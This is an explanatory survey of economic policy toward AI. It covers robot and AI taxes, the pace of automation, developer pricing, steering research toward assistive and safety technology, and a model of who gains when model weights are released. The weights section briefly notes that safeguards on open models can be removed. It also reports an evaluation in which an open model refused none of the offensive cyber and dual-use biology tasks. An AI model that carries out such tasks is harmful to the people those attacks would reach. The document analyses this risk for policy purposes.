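Costinot and Werning (2022) show in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that the best tax on robots depends mainly on how robots change wages at each level of the income distribution. Economists can measure these changes, so the approach doesn't require modeling which jobs robots take.

One of their formulas comes from a thought experiment. The government raises the robot tax slightly and adjusts the income tax so that people at every income level are exactly as well off as before. If money is left over, the increase was worthwhile. The money comes from the narrower wage gap, which makes it cheaper to redistribute income. Against this, the economy loses the tax rate times the fall in robot purchases, because those robots were worth that much more to businesses than they cost to make. In simplified form, the best tax is therefore

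$$t=\frac{\text{gain from a narrower wage gap}}{\text{fall in robot purchases}}$$

If a small increase in the tax cuts robot purchases by $100 million and the narrower wage gap is worth $3 million, the best tax is 3 percent.

Costinot and Werning take the effect of robots on wages from a US study by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Costinot and Werning's April 2022 draft puts the best tax on robots at between 3.8 and 6.4 percent. The published version puts it at 1 to 3.7 percent, according to *Should we tax robots?*, an MIT News article (Dizikes 2022). The best tariff on imports is about 0.1 percent or less. Chinese imports affected US wages about as much as robots did, but the US spends far more on imports than on robots, so each dollar of imports reduced wages less.

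The same reasoning suggests a low tax on AI if businesses spend heavily on it. If AI affected wages as much as robots do but businesses spent ten times as much on it, the formula would give a tax about a tenth as large, other things being equal.

Further automation can also lower the best tax on robots even if it increases inequality, because an extra robot changes wages less when there are already many. In Costinot and Werning's model, technological progress is always welcome, even though the government can use only a limited set of taxes. Their work therefore supports using somewhat fewer robots at any given time, but not preventing engineers from inventing better ones. This assumes the government sets the robot tax well and adjusts the income tax to match.

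### Workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) find a reason to slow automation that doesn't depend on wanting to reduce inequality. A displaced worker's income falls, then partly recovers after the worker moves to another occupation. Borrowing would make the few bad years easier, but many workers can't borrow, so they have to cut their spending when they are poorest.

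When companies decide how much to automate, they don't take into account that an extra dollar can be worth more to a worker now than later. Suppose a worker who can't borrow has $30,000 to spend this year and $60,000 in a later year. With log utility, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to the worker this year as in the later year. A company automates until the last machine just breaks even, so delaying that machine costs the company almost nothing. The delay gives the worker some income now in exchange for income later, which is a good trade for this worker.

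To estimate the gain from slowing automation, Beraja and Zorzi fitted a larger model to the automation of routine work in the United States since 1980. In the model, workers get only occasional chances to change occupation. The first time they switch, they permanently lose 18 percent of their productivity because some of their skills no longer apply. They can save but not borrow, and unemployment benefits replace 40 percent of their pay. Wages in automated occupations eventually fall about 36 percent below those in other occupations.

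Without a tax, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy lengthens this to 22 years by taxing new automation. The tax starts at 5 percent, rises to 6.5 percent over a decade and disappears after about 25 years. The next table shows the gains and losses as permanent changes in consumption.

| Group | Effect of the best tax |
|---|---|
| Workers who start in automated occupations | +0.80% |
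| Workers who start in other occupations | −0.19% |
| Future workers | −0.08% |
| Everybody | +0.20% |

The total gain is small, and it stays between 0.19 and 0.29 percent when Beraja and Zorzi change their main assumptions one at a time. Their 2022 draft reported a gain of 4 percent, twenty times as much. The size of the gain has therefore been sensitive to how they build the model, and it is less reliable than the finding that there is a gain.

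AI may well spread faster than earlier automation, which could increase the gains from slowing it down. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains when the wage gap opened faster than it did in the data. But automation in their model raises consumption by only 5.3 percent over 40 years. If AI made the economy grow by 10 percent a year, as in some models of extinction risk, each year of delay would sacrifice far more consumption.

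They also suggest milder policies than a new tax. Governments that subsidise investment in automation could reduce the subsidy until workers have adjusted, much as South Korea did with its tax credits. Governments could also make companies that replace workers with machines pay severance or higher payroll taxes.

### How a public-spirited developer would price AI

AI companies could slow automation themselves by charging more. But Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, find that a developer that cares about society as well as profit should usually charge less than the profit-maximising price.

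They begin with a textbook rule for a company that has no competitors:

$$\frac{P-MC}{P}=\frac{M}{\varepsilon}$$

Here P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. For a company that cares only about profit, M is 1. If M is 0, the company sells at cost. Lehr and Restrepo let M depend on the developer's aims:

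$$M=1-\mu+\mu G+\lambda S$$

The weight μ is how much the developer cares about everybody's welfare. A higher μ lowers the price, because cheaper AI reaches more users. G measures whether the AI competes mostly with poorer people, which raises the price, or with richer people, which lowers it. The weight λ is how much the developer wants to avoid wage cuts, and S is larger when many people still do the work and when they are poorly paid.

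The paper applies this formula to 525 US occupations. It assumes that AI does the same work as people at half the cost, and that 4 percent of the remaining workers leave each occupation every year. The welfare-minded developer would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy, while the stability-minded developer would do so to raise the average displaced worker's wages by $2.

The next table applies the resulting markups to a low-paid job in which people earned $20 an hour and AI costs $10 an hour.

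| What the developer cares about | Price at first | Price in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $13.20 | $15.00 |
| Profit and welfare | $11.50 | $12.00 |
| Profit and stable wages | more than $13.20 | $15.00 |
| Profit, welfare and stable wages | $13.30 | $12.00 |
| Welfare and stable wages, as a planner | $10.70 | $10.00 |

Since people and AI do identical work in the model, these are also the new hourly wages. The planner lets pay in this job fall by almost half. A monopoly already protects workers by overcharging customers, and Lehr and Restrepo conclude that adding a tax would mostly hurt people who already have too little access to AI.

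Inequality has little effect on the result, because low-paid workers don't all live in poor households. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of the income distribution, while many of the poorest households have no wages to lose. According to the paper, moving a dollar to people in the lowest-paid jobs yields a redistributive benefit of only about one cent. Concern for stable wages has a larger effect, but that effect shrinks as people leave the occupation.

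The model probably understates the harm to workers. It values each dollar a person loses equally, whether the person loses 5 percent of their pay or half of it, and it leaves out the borrowing problem that Beraja and Zorzi consider central. Hardship enters only through λ, and Lehr and Restrepo chose that weight for illustration. (Restrepo also discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

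The advice also depends on market power, because competition between AI companies strengthens the case for a tax. In an extension with several identical developers, two that care only about profit would charge $11.50, the same as the single developer that also values welfare. With five, the formula gives about $10.60, slightly below the planner's price, so a tax would be justified in this job, but only of around 1 percent.

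### Why households might block useful AI

People who can't share in AI's profits may want to stop AI even when it would raise total income. Chen (2026) shows this in *Hedging the Singularity* with a household that represents ordinary investors and receives 70 percent of all consumption. Each year, there is a 1 percent chance that a sudden improvement in AI raises total consumption by half. If that happens, the household has a 70 percent chance of receiving all consumption, which would more than double its own. Otherwise, its share is cut in half and its consumption falls by a quarter.

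The household can veto AI development by giving up 1 percent of its consumption forever. In Chen's example it does so, because it fears the bad outcome more than it values the good one. Owning part of every AI business would protect the household, but the public can't buy founders' stakes or shares in private companies, and some of the companies don't exist yet. If the household could buy these stakes, its consumption would rise by half in either outcome, and it would no longer want the veto.

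An AI system wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in a preface that the general result about the veto is correct only without extinction risk. The example includes a 5 percent chance that the sudden improvement kills everybody, so the general result doesn't apply to it. But the example still produces a veto when recalculated without that risk.

However, the example's result depends on people being extremely cautious. It sets risk aversion, γ, at 10, which makes an extra dollar about 18 times as valuable after a 25 percent loss of consumption. Without extinction risk, the household vetoes development only if γ is above about 9. With γ at 4, the value Chen uses to explain the prices of AI shares, the household would welcome development even if a veto cost nothing. The example shows how narrow ownership could create opposition to useful AI, but it is weak evidence that narrow ownership causes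 most of today's opposition.

Payments can replace the missing shares. In Chen's formula, taxing the AI owners' consumption at 20 percent after the bad outcome would restore the household's original consumption, even if a tenth of the money were wasted. In a more extreme scenario, output rises tenfold but the household's share falls by 95 percent. A 30 percent tax would then leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even with about a quarter of the money wasted. Chen suggests designing such payments in advance.

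### When payments are better than delay

Paying the workers who lose out is usually better than a ban, because it transfers income instead of destroying it. In the translation example, banning the system for a year would save the translators $20 million but cost everybody else $50 million. Everybody else would do better to pay the translators instead, as long as at least 40 cents of every dollar reached the translators.

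A small slowdown, by contrast, can protect workers with little waste. Some uses of AI gain businesses only slightly more than they cost workers, for instance $2.1 million against $2 million. If the government stopped only uses like these, businesses would lose $1.05 for each dollar that workers kept. Few schemes that compensate workers with payments waste so little. A tax of a few percent has a similar effect, because it discourages the least valuable uses first.

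Beraja and Zorzi argue that compensating workers with payments would be expensive. Giving workers in automated occupations the same benefit as a tax on automation would cost about $19,000 per person, and the government would be short by $923 billion even after collecting money from other workers. But that shortfall is a total for the whole transition. It equals about $18 billion a year at the rate they use to convert yearly budgets into totals, or roughly 0.25% of what workers in the model earn. A rich country could afford that. It would be harder to identify the workers who had lost income to automation and keep paying them for decades.

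Broader payments avoid that task but do less for the people who lose most. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* examines which policy American workers would choose for themselves. In the long run, they would tax capital more heavily than labour to fund a partial basic income. But during the transition, they would do best with lower capital taxes and smaller payments, presumably because investment raises their later wages. Even this policy would raise their welfare by only 0.7 percent.

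If the main problem is that displaced workers have difficulty borrowing, the government could lend them money and collect repayments only once their income recovers. Private insurance is less promising, since an insurer would face claims from a whole occupation at once. Shared ownership works only if people receive their shares before the profits arrive.

The case for payments is strongest when AI raises output a great deal, the government can identify the workers who lose out, and workers trust that the money will keep coming. It is weaker if AI saves businesses little, payments take years to organise, or people value the work itself as well as the wage. A short slowdown could give a government time to set up the payments. The slowdown would have to restrict deployment, because existing models can replace some workers.

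### How much the evidence covers AI

None of these estimates uses data on jobs lost to the AI models of 2026. The robot tax estimates rely on data about machines that spread through factories and offices over decades. In the study behind Costinot and Werning's estimate, each extra robot in US manufacturing between 1990 and 2007 replaced about 3.3 workers, as Dizikes reports. One extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent. It isn't obvious how many chatbot subscriptions would equal one robot, so these figures can't simply be applied to AI.

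The studies of AI that Lehr and Restrepo cite measure gains in productivity, which can destroy jobs or create them. In one experiment, AI doubled output per worker in writing tasks, and in another study it raised output in customer service by 15 percent. If each writer produces twice as much and customers want only 50 percent more writing, a quarter of the writers lose their jobs. If customers want three times as much, employment rises by half.

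Estimates of which jobs AI could do are poor evidence of job losses, but they help show who is at risk. Lehr and Restrepo find that the most exposed occupations are spread across the income distribution, unlike the routine jobs in the earlier models. A policy aimed only at low-paid workers would miss many of the people affected.

The economists' July 2026 warning about unemployment is not a measurement either. Total employment may be a late signal, because a company can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anybody, and young people who never get a first job don't appear in any count of layoffs. They would also miss the experience that leads to senior positions. In the robot-tax model by Rebelo and colleagues, young people need the least protection because they can still choose another occupation. If AI mainly replaces beginners, a tax designed to protect older workers until they retire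 would help the wrong age group.

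## Taxes and subsidies that change which AI is developed

A slowdown gives workers more time to adjust to AI but doesn't change what the AI does. Governments can also try to change which systems companies build, for example by paying for research on AI that assists workers or protects against attacks. The economic theory behind such policies is directed technical change, which explains how prices, market size and policy determine which technologies get researched.

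### Why an early lead can last

Suppose technology A has a quality of 100 and technology B has 80, and a year of research improves either one by 5 percent. A company that works on A can offer 105 next year, while one that works on B can offer only 84. All the research therefore goes to A and its lead grows, which economists call path dependence.

If a government pays for research on B instead, B reaches 102 after five years, while A stays at 100. Companies then prefer to work on B even without the subsidy, so it can end. If A first advances for five years, it reaches 128, and B then needs ten years of support to overtake it.

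The delay also makes switching less worthwhile. After an immediate switch, B's quality is always 20 percent below what A would have reached, compared with 37 percent below after a five-year delay. If B is harmless, an immediate switch is worthwhile in the long run when A's harm exceeds 20 percent of its benefits, but the delayed switch is worthwhile only when the harm exceeds 37 percent.

Nuclear power may have followed this pattern. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) recounts that heavy-water reactors were probably safer than light-water ones and at first cheaper to run. But submarine developers chose light-water reactors, private companies built on that work, and other designs fell behind.

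*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, by Aghion and several co-authors, provides broader evidence from car industry patents across 80 countries. Companies patented more clean technology when fuel prices, including taxes, were higher, but they also tended to continue with whatever they and others had worked on before. *Power Couple?* (2026) adds that infrastructure, regulation, skills and past investments make energy systems hard to change. A government might therefore have to support B for some time after its quality has overtaken A's.

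### When temporary support is enough

The standard model comes from Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. Their economy uses clean and dirty inputs, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, and each researcher chooses which to improve. The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d}=\frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\times\left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\times\frac{L_c}{L_d}\times\frac{A_c}{A_d}$$

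Here η is the chance that research succeeds, p the price of the input, L the number of workers who produce it and A the quality reached so far. The exponent depends on α, the share of machines in production, which is one third in their example. Higher prices attract researchers to the lagging technology. But if buyers can easily replace one input with the other, the leading technology's larger market and higher quality outweigh the effect of prices. Without intervention, all research then goes to the dirty input until the environment collapses.

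What it takes to prevent the collapse depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily one input replaces the other:

| Elasticity of substitution | What prevents a disaster |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Only an end to long-run growth |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | Permanent intervention |
| 1.5 or more | A temporary subsidy for clean research, if it starts early enough |

In the middle case, clean growth makes the whole economy richer, so demand for the dirty input still rises. At an elasticity of 1.2, dirty production would grow by 0.4 percent a year even after all research had become clean.

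The best policy combines a tax with a research subsidy. The tax makes polluters account for the damage they do now, and the subsidy corrects for researchers ignoring how much their discoveries will help later researchers. A tax alone can also redirect research, but in one of the paper's examples it would have to start 40 times higher than it would alongside a subsidy. With the same elasticity but a lower discount rate, delaying the policy by ten years would reduce welfare as much as losing 8.5 percent of consumption every year. Even a temporary carbon tax can last a very long time. With less substitutable inputs and the higher discount rate, it would keep rising for more than 185 years.

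Nobody has measured these elasticities for AI. A system that assists radiologists and one that replaces them do much the same work, so they may be close substitutes, and temporary support for the assistive system could be enough. Much safety research makes existing AI less dangerous without replacing it, like a filter on a chimney. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a subsidy for clean research of this kind must be permanent and that it reduces long-run growth. If the comparison holds, governments should expect to fund AI safety research indefinitely.

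### Favouring technology that raises wages

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask which technologies a planner should favour for the sake of workers. If the winners can't compensate the losers, the planner has to consider who earns the money as well as how much a technology produces. Their tax on a technology can be written as

$$\tau=\sum_i(1-m_i)\,\Delta I_i$$

where ΔIᵢ is the change in group i's income, and mᵢ is the value of an extra dollar to that group compared with the average. A negative result means a subsidy.

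As an illustration, suppose an extra dollar is worth 1.25 to workers and 0.75 to owners. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Replaces workers | Assists workers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in owners' income | +130 | +20 |
| Change in workers' income | −30 | +40 |
| Total | +100 | +60 |
| Tax | 40 | −5 |
| Total after tax | 60 | 65 |

Without the tax, companies choose the technology that replaces workers. With it, they choose the one that assists them.

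Payments to workers could do better if enough of the money reached them. The government would have to get $70 million to workers to leave them as well off under the first technology as under the second. Owners could afford this and still come out ahead as long as at least 64 cents of each dollar reached workers. This fits the finding in the 2026 version of the paper that steering technology is worth more when social safety nets are less efficient (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026).

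They also find that the benefits of steering first rise as technology makes labour less valuable, but past a critical point they fall and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. If wages supply only a twentieth of people's income, a 10 percent rise in wages adds 0.5 percent to that income. The output lost by choosing the weaker technology may also grow. If the replacing technology brought owners $1,030 million instead of $130 million, payments would be better even if only 7 cents of each dollar reached the recipients. Korinek's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, therefore presents steering as a way to buy time while governments prepare other ways of sharing income.

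Steering need not reduce output. Korinek and Stiglitz show that when workers have bargaining power, companies may choose a less productive technology because it makes workers easier to replace. Discouraging that choice can raise both wages and output.

Governments could start by removing existing distortions. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists Acemoglu's proposals, which include taxing labour and capital equally and subsidising research on AI that complements people. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and the employer pays another $10,000 in tax, while an untaxed machine does the same work for $45,000. The company saves $5,000 by buying the machine, although the economy uses $5,000 more in resources. Unlike the robot taxes discussed earlier, equal taxes would remove this incentive without requiring anyone to decide which machines count as robots.

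### Banning a path or making companies pay for harm

Gans compares a ban on research, a ban on use, a tax on use, and liability for harm as responses to a technology that people already know to be harmful. In his model, each successful round of research adds the same value, say 10. If the technology does damage of 15, using it produces a net loss of 5 after one successful round and a net gain of 5 after two.

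A ban on use gives up the chance of this second improvement, because nobody can profit from research on a banned product. A ban on research alone is worse, because people keep using the version that loses 5 and nobody is allowed to improve it. A tax equal to the damage stops people from using that version but still rewards researchers who improve the technology enough to justify its harm.

Liability works best because the alternative technology might be harmful too. Gans assumes that the regulator can tax only proven harms, so the tax pushes too many researchers toward an alternative whose dangers nobody has yet discovered. Companies that would be liable for those dangers have a reason to consider them in advance. Liability still works best in the model even if companies can't pay more than the technology earns.

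In some cases, the planner should even put most researchers on the harmful technology. With the numbers above, this is true if the alternative has not yet produced anything useful and has more than a one in three chance of being just as harmful.

These results depend on the harm being moderate. If the damage were above 20, even a second improvement would not make the harmful technology worth using, and Gans accepts that the case for bans would be stronger. People in his model can also switch technologies freely, and earlier discoveries soon become available to everyone, so the model omits much of the lock-in that he describes in nuclear power. His regulator acts only after use has revealed the harm, so his ranking is little help in judging a precautionary ban before release.

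### Speeding up protection

A government can also steer research towards safety by changing the order in which technologies arrive. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues propose this for risks from AI and synthetic biology. The working-paper version distinguishes technologies that reduce the risks of others from safer substitutes. A vaccine, for example, protects against a virus without replacing the laboratory tools that could create it, while clean energy is a substitute for fossil fuels. The forum post *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* notes that Bostrom set out the idea in *Superintelligence*.

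Suppose AI will make it easy to design a dangerous virus in ten years, and a reliable defence will arrive three years later. If the chance of an attack is 5 percent in each of those three years, the chance of at least one attack is about 14 percent. Developing the defence two years sooner cuts that risk to 5 percent, and so does delaying the dangerous capability by two years. Delaying both by two years leaves the risk at 14 percent. A cap on the overall pace of AI therefore reduces this risk only if work on the defence continues at its former speed.

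Protective research may also slow dangerous research by competing for the same people. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a 2016 model by Jones in which inventors choose between ordinary and safety technologies. In that model, growth takes researchers away from safety, though it isn't bad in itself. A subsidy that moves experts from building more capable AI to protecting against it would slow dangerous research and speed up protection, while one that trains new experts would only speed up protection.

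Whether other policies work can also depend on how productive safety research is. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research is only a quarter as productive as in his main scenario. A ceiling on risk then raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because it slows development so much that the world spends many more months in danger. Whether the ceiling raises or lowers that chance depends on how he scales the danger, but the result is a reason to fund safety research before relying on such a ceiling.

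The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities, to fund research on keeping advanced AI under human control. At £150,000 per researcher, that would pay for 100 people for one year. This is a useful addition to a small field, but far too little to change which kind of AI is most profitable to build.

### Whether governments can choose well

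Officials would need to know which technologies help people, and subsidising a technology because it makes workers more productive could lower their wages. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if machines and workers need each other, a planner who wants higher wages should favour innovations that make machines more productive over those that make workers more productive. Consider a company with 100 trucks and 100 drivers. Software that lets one driver operate two trucks doubles each driver's productivity, but the company then needs only 50 drivers unless it buys more trucks. Cheaper trucks would increase its demand for drivers.

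General-purpose AI also may not have separate paths. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites an experiment in which an AI assistant made programmers 56 percent faster, and observes that AI companies have moved from assisting programmers towards replacing them. Both uses can rely on the same underlying model. If half of each improvement in B carried over to A in the earlier illustration, B would need ten years of support to overtake A instead of five. If every improvement carried over in full, B would never overtake A.

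Steering is therefore more promising for products built on a model, such as diagnostic tools for doctors, and for separate defences, such as vaccines, than for the general models themselves. Some defences are in between because they rely on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, uses models that can find security flaws, so it protects mainly by giving defenders access first.

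A tax on AI also has to define what it covers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI is even harder to define than a robot, because it is intangible and built into many other products. Companies can move data centres, patents or reported profits to countries with lower taxes. Research subsidies are less likely to drive companies abroad, but they give companies a reason to describe whatever they already do as safe or helpful to workers. If 70 percent of the subsidised research would have happened anyway, each extra pound of research costs taxpayers £3.33.

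Established companies may also capture the subsidies. Hazra and colleagues say that leading AI companies lobby for favourable policies, and that governments encourage this by giving certain companies preferential subsidies and national security contracts. Independent reviewers and open results would help prevent capture. A condition for ending the support, such as B attracting research without it, would also help, though companies that depend on the money would have a reason to argue that B still isn't ready.

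### A subsidy or a ban when the danger is uncertain

Another invented example compares the two policies. Technology A is worth 100 if it is safe. If it is harmful, it does some damage before people discover the harm and abandon it. Technology B is safe and worth 80, but nobody develops it unless the government bans A or spends 10 subsidizing B.

| Policy | 20% chance of harm, damage of 20 | 50% chance of harm, damage of 20 | 20% chance of harm, damage of 200 |
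|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 76 | 40 | 40 |
| Subsidise B | 82 | 70 | 46 |
| Ban A | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The subsidy is best in the first case because people can use A if it proves safe and still have B if it doesn't. With damage of 20, the ban is better when the chance of harm is above 25 percent. The ban is also much better if A could do great damage before anyone notices.

But a ban relies heavily on the regulator being right about B. If B turned out to be worth only 40, the ban would be worth 40 in the first case, while the subsidy would still be worth 74. A regulator who is unsure about both technologies has good reason to start with a subsidy, as long as the possible damage is limited.

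Governments can also subsidise B and restrict only the most dangerous uses of A. If such a restriction cut the possible damage from 200 to 20, the value of the subsidy in the last case would rise from 46 to 82. The restriction would be worth adopting if it cost less than 36, and the combination would be better than a complete ban if the restriction cost less than 2.

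## Who gains capability when model weights are released

Taxes, subsidies and bans can change which AI systems companies build, but a company that has built a model must still decide who may use it. The security argument for withholding the weights is that doing so delays attackers' access to a dangerous capability while defenders prepare. Whether that works depends on how soon attackers and defenders could each get an equivalent capability elsewhere.

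### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Suppose 200 fraudsters would use a newly published model, but 170 already have something just as good. The release then adds only the fraud committed by the other 30. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, by Daniel Commey, credits this standard to Kapoor and colleagues. They trace both the benefits and the harms of open models to the fact that users can customise them and developers can barely monitor them.

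If nobody has an equivalent model today but another company will publish one in four months, releasing the weights now adds four months of misuse and four months of useful work.

Judged by marginal risk, each release can look harmless even when a series of them is not. If each of ten open models is 10 percent more capable than the one before, each developer adds little, yet capability grows 2.6-fold. A similar problem arises when several companies are about to publish equivalent models. Each company's release changes almost nothing if the others publish anyway, although together they could keep the capability out of circulation. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one developer who can't influence the others, but it is too lenient for a government that could restrict all of them at once.

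### Three groups and four policies

In Commey's model, a developer has already built an AI model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the developer withholds the AI model. Opportunistic misusers have few resources, and their number grows as access gets easier. Defenders are the many separate people and organisations that maintain and protect software.

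The developer chooses one of four policies:

- Controlled access through the provider.
- A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the developer publishes the weights after a set time.
- Safeguarded open weights, which the developer publishes at once with default protections, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. Sophisticated users can remove these.
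- Minimally restricted open weights, which the developer publishes at once with hardly any protections.

If the developer withholds the weights, each group gets an adequate substitute at a constant hazard rate λ, called its substitution rate, and waits 1/λ on average. A group may have several routes to a substitute, including theft, its own research and a competitor's release, and its substitution rate is the sum of their rates. For example, a group with a rate of 1 a year from competitors and 0.5 a year from its own research has a total rate of 1.5 a year, so it waits eight months on average. Commey's main example uses rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

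### Whom a restriction delays

Commey adds up the time each group can expect to spend with the capability under controlled access, and discounts later years at rate ρ. Adversaries (S) then have this advantage over defenders (D):

$$A_S-A_D=\frac{\lambda_S-\lambda_D}{(\lambda_S+\rho)(\lambda_D+\rho)}$$

Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access (the expression is positive) exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D). With the rates above and Commey's discount rate of 35 percent a year, the advantage is 0.18 years, or about two months.

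A policymaker may care more about a particular date. If a usable model gives group i a capability of q, releasing it today raises the group's expected capability at date t by

$$\Delta C_i=q_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have no substitute at that date. The next table uses the same rates, with q set to 1 for everyone and opportunistic misusers assumed never to find a substitute on their own.

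| Group | Capability added after 1 year | Capability added after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Defenders | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunistic misusers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Release helps opportunistic misusers most. It also helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, which is the point advocates of open weights usually stress. If a unit of capability did as much good with defenders as harm with each of the other two groups, release would add 0.50 units of benefit and 1.39 units of harm after one year. For the security effects alone to justify release, each unit would have to do nearly three times as much good with defenders as harm with the other groups.

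Release can even help sophisticated adversaries more than defenders. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, so release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders. In another, adversaries find substitutes faster, but release still helps them more because the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders.

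### When release beats control

The faster adversaries can find a substitute, the less controlled access protects against them. Commey derives a threshold from a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to the adversaries' capability:

$$\lambda_S^*=\rho\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

Release is better than control if adversaries substitute faster than this. Here θ is the share of the adversaries' harm that the other effects of release would not offset. These include the benefits to users, stronger defences, opportunistic misuse and any lasting loss from being unable to withdraw the weights.

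Suppose adversaries with the model would do harm of 10 a year, and the other effects of release have a net value of 6 a year. Then θ is 0.4, and with a discount rate of 35 percent the threshold is 0.23 a year, so release is better if adversaries would otherwise wait less than about four years on average to get the model. If the other effects are worth only 2 a year, θ rises to 0.8, and release is better only if the average wait would be under nine months.

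There may also be no threshold. If opportunistic misuse and lasting losses outweigh the benefits of release, control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Even if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, so that withholding the weights does not weaken it and deprives defenders of a tool, withholding may still be worthwhile to prevent misuse by others.

### A head start for defenders

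A defender-first window is meant to combine early protection with later openness. It gives defenders a head start only if they have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Receiving the model early is not enough. If selected defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

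Commey considers a one-year window with a deployment rate of 0.5 and an adversary substitution rate of 4, so defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. The chance that defenders finish within the window and before adversaries is 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 11 percent. An unlimited window would barely raise this chance, because adversaries usually finish first.

The following table applies the formula to other cases. The five-month deployment time and the 13-month wait correspond to Commey's main example.

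| Defenders' average deployment time | Adversaries' average wait | Success with a 3-month window | Success with a 1-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 11% |
| 2 years | 13 months | 10% | 26% |
| 5 months | 3 months | 31% | 38% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 42% | 70% |

Extending the window from three months to a year adds little against fast adversaries, but shortening the deployment time from two years to five months more than triples the chance of success. Commey therefore recommends tying public release to milestones, such as tested fixes and the number of systems protected, rather than to a date alone.

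The formula is probably too optimistic in some respects. It treats protection as a single event, but organisations install fixes at very different speeds. It also ignores fixes that fail and leaks from the selected defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that an open model could endanger Firefox users between the publication of a security fix and its delivery.

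Governments have begun to work on deployment. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks security flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to act. Commey notes that the announcement doesn't include how quickly organisations fix the flaws, so it gives no estimate of μ. Anthropic's Project Glasswing includes no promise to publish the weights later, so it is closer to controlled access than to a defender-first window.

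### Which policy wins the simulation

Commey's full simulation compares all four policies and lets a large gap between attackers and defenders do disproportionate harm. The inputs are illustrative assumptions and not estimates from data. In the main example, the policies rank as follows, with higher numbers better:

| Policy | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 |
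| Controlled access | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 |

The gap between the first two is small. The length of the window is not a recommendation either, because the simulation allows at most two years.

Safeguarded weights do well in the example only under the assumption that safeguards deter much of the opportunistic misuse (62 percent) while making defenders only 13 percent less effective. When the example is recalculated with other values, controlled access is better than safeguarded open weights if safeguards deter less than about 42 percent of this misuse. Below about 18 percent, controlled access is also better than the defender-first window, because the window also ends with a public release.

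Current models give little reason to expect such strong deterrence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks. Evaluators are more skilled than most opportunistic misusers, so their tests don't measure deterrence directly, but a model that refuses none of these tasks is unlikely to deter misusers through refusals.

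The discount rate of 35 percent is also far higher than the 2 to 5 percent used in most of the other models of AI policy. At 35 percent, a harm ten years away counts for only 3 percent as much as the same harm today. At 5 percent, immediate release with safeguards becomes the best policy and controlled access does much worse, because the model treats any delay to adversaries as temporary and the benefits of openness as permanent. A more patient planner would presumably also see greater harm in releasing weights that nobody can recall, but this recalculation keeps that harm the same.

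Commey tests many other assumptions by running the model at 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread across chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights are best at 43.6 percent of these combinations, the defender-first window at 31.3 percent, controlled access at 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights at 6.8 percent. These shares depend on the ranges chosen, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is best.

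Widening the ranges raises the share of points where controlled access is best from 7.7 to 32.3 percent, almost equal to the 33.4 percent for safeguarded open weights. The share for minimally restricted weights rises from 0.5 to 10.6 percent. The simulation therefore can't support a claim such as "openness is usually best", but it does show that each policy can be best under some assumptions.

It is more useful for finding out which inputs matter. The next table shows how often controlled access wins in the lowest and highest quarters of each input's range.

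| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of openness to users | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Risk of a lasting failure by the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Adversaries' speed relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |

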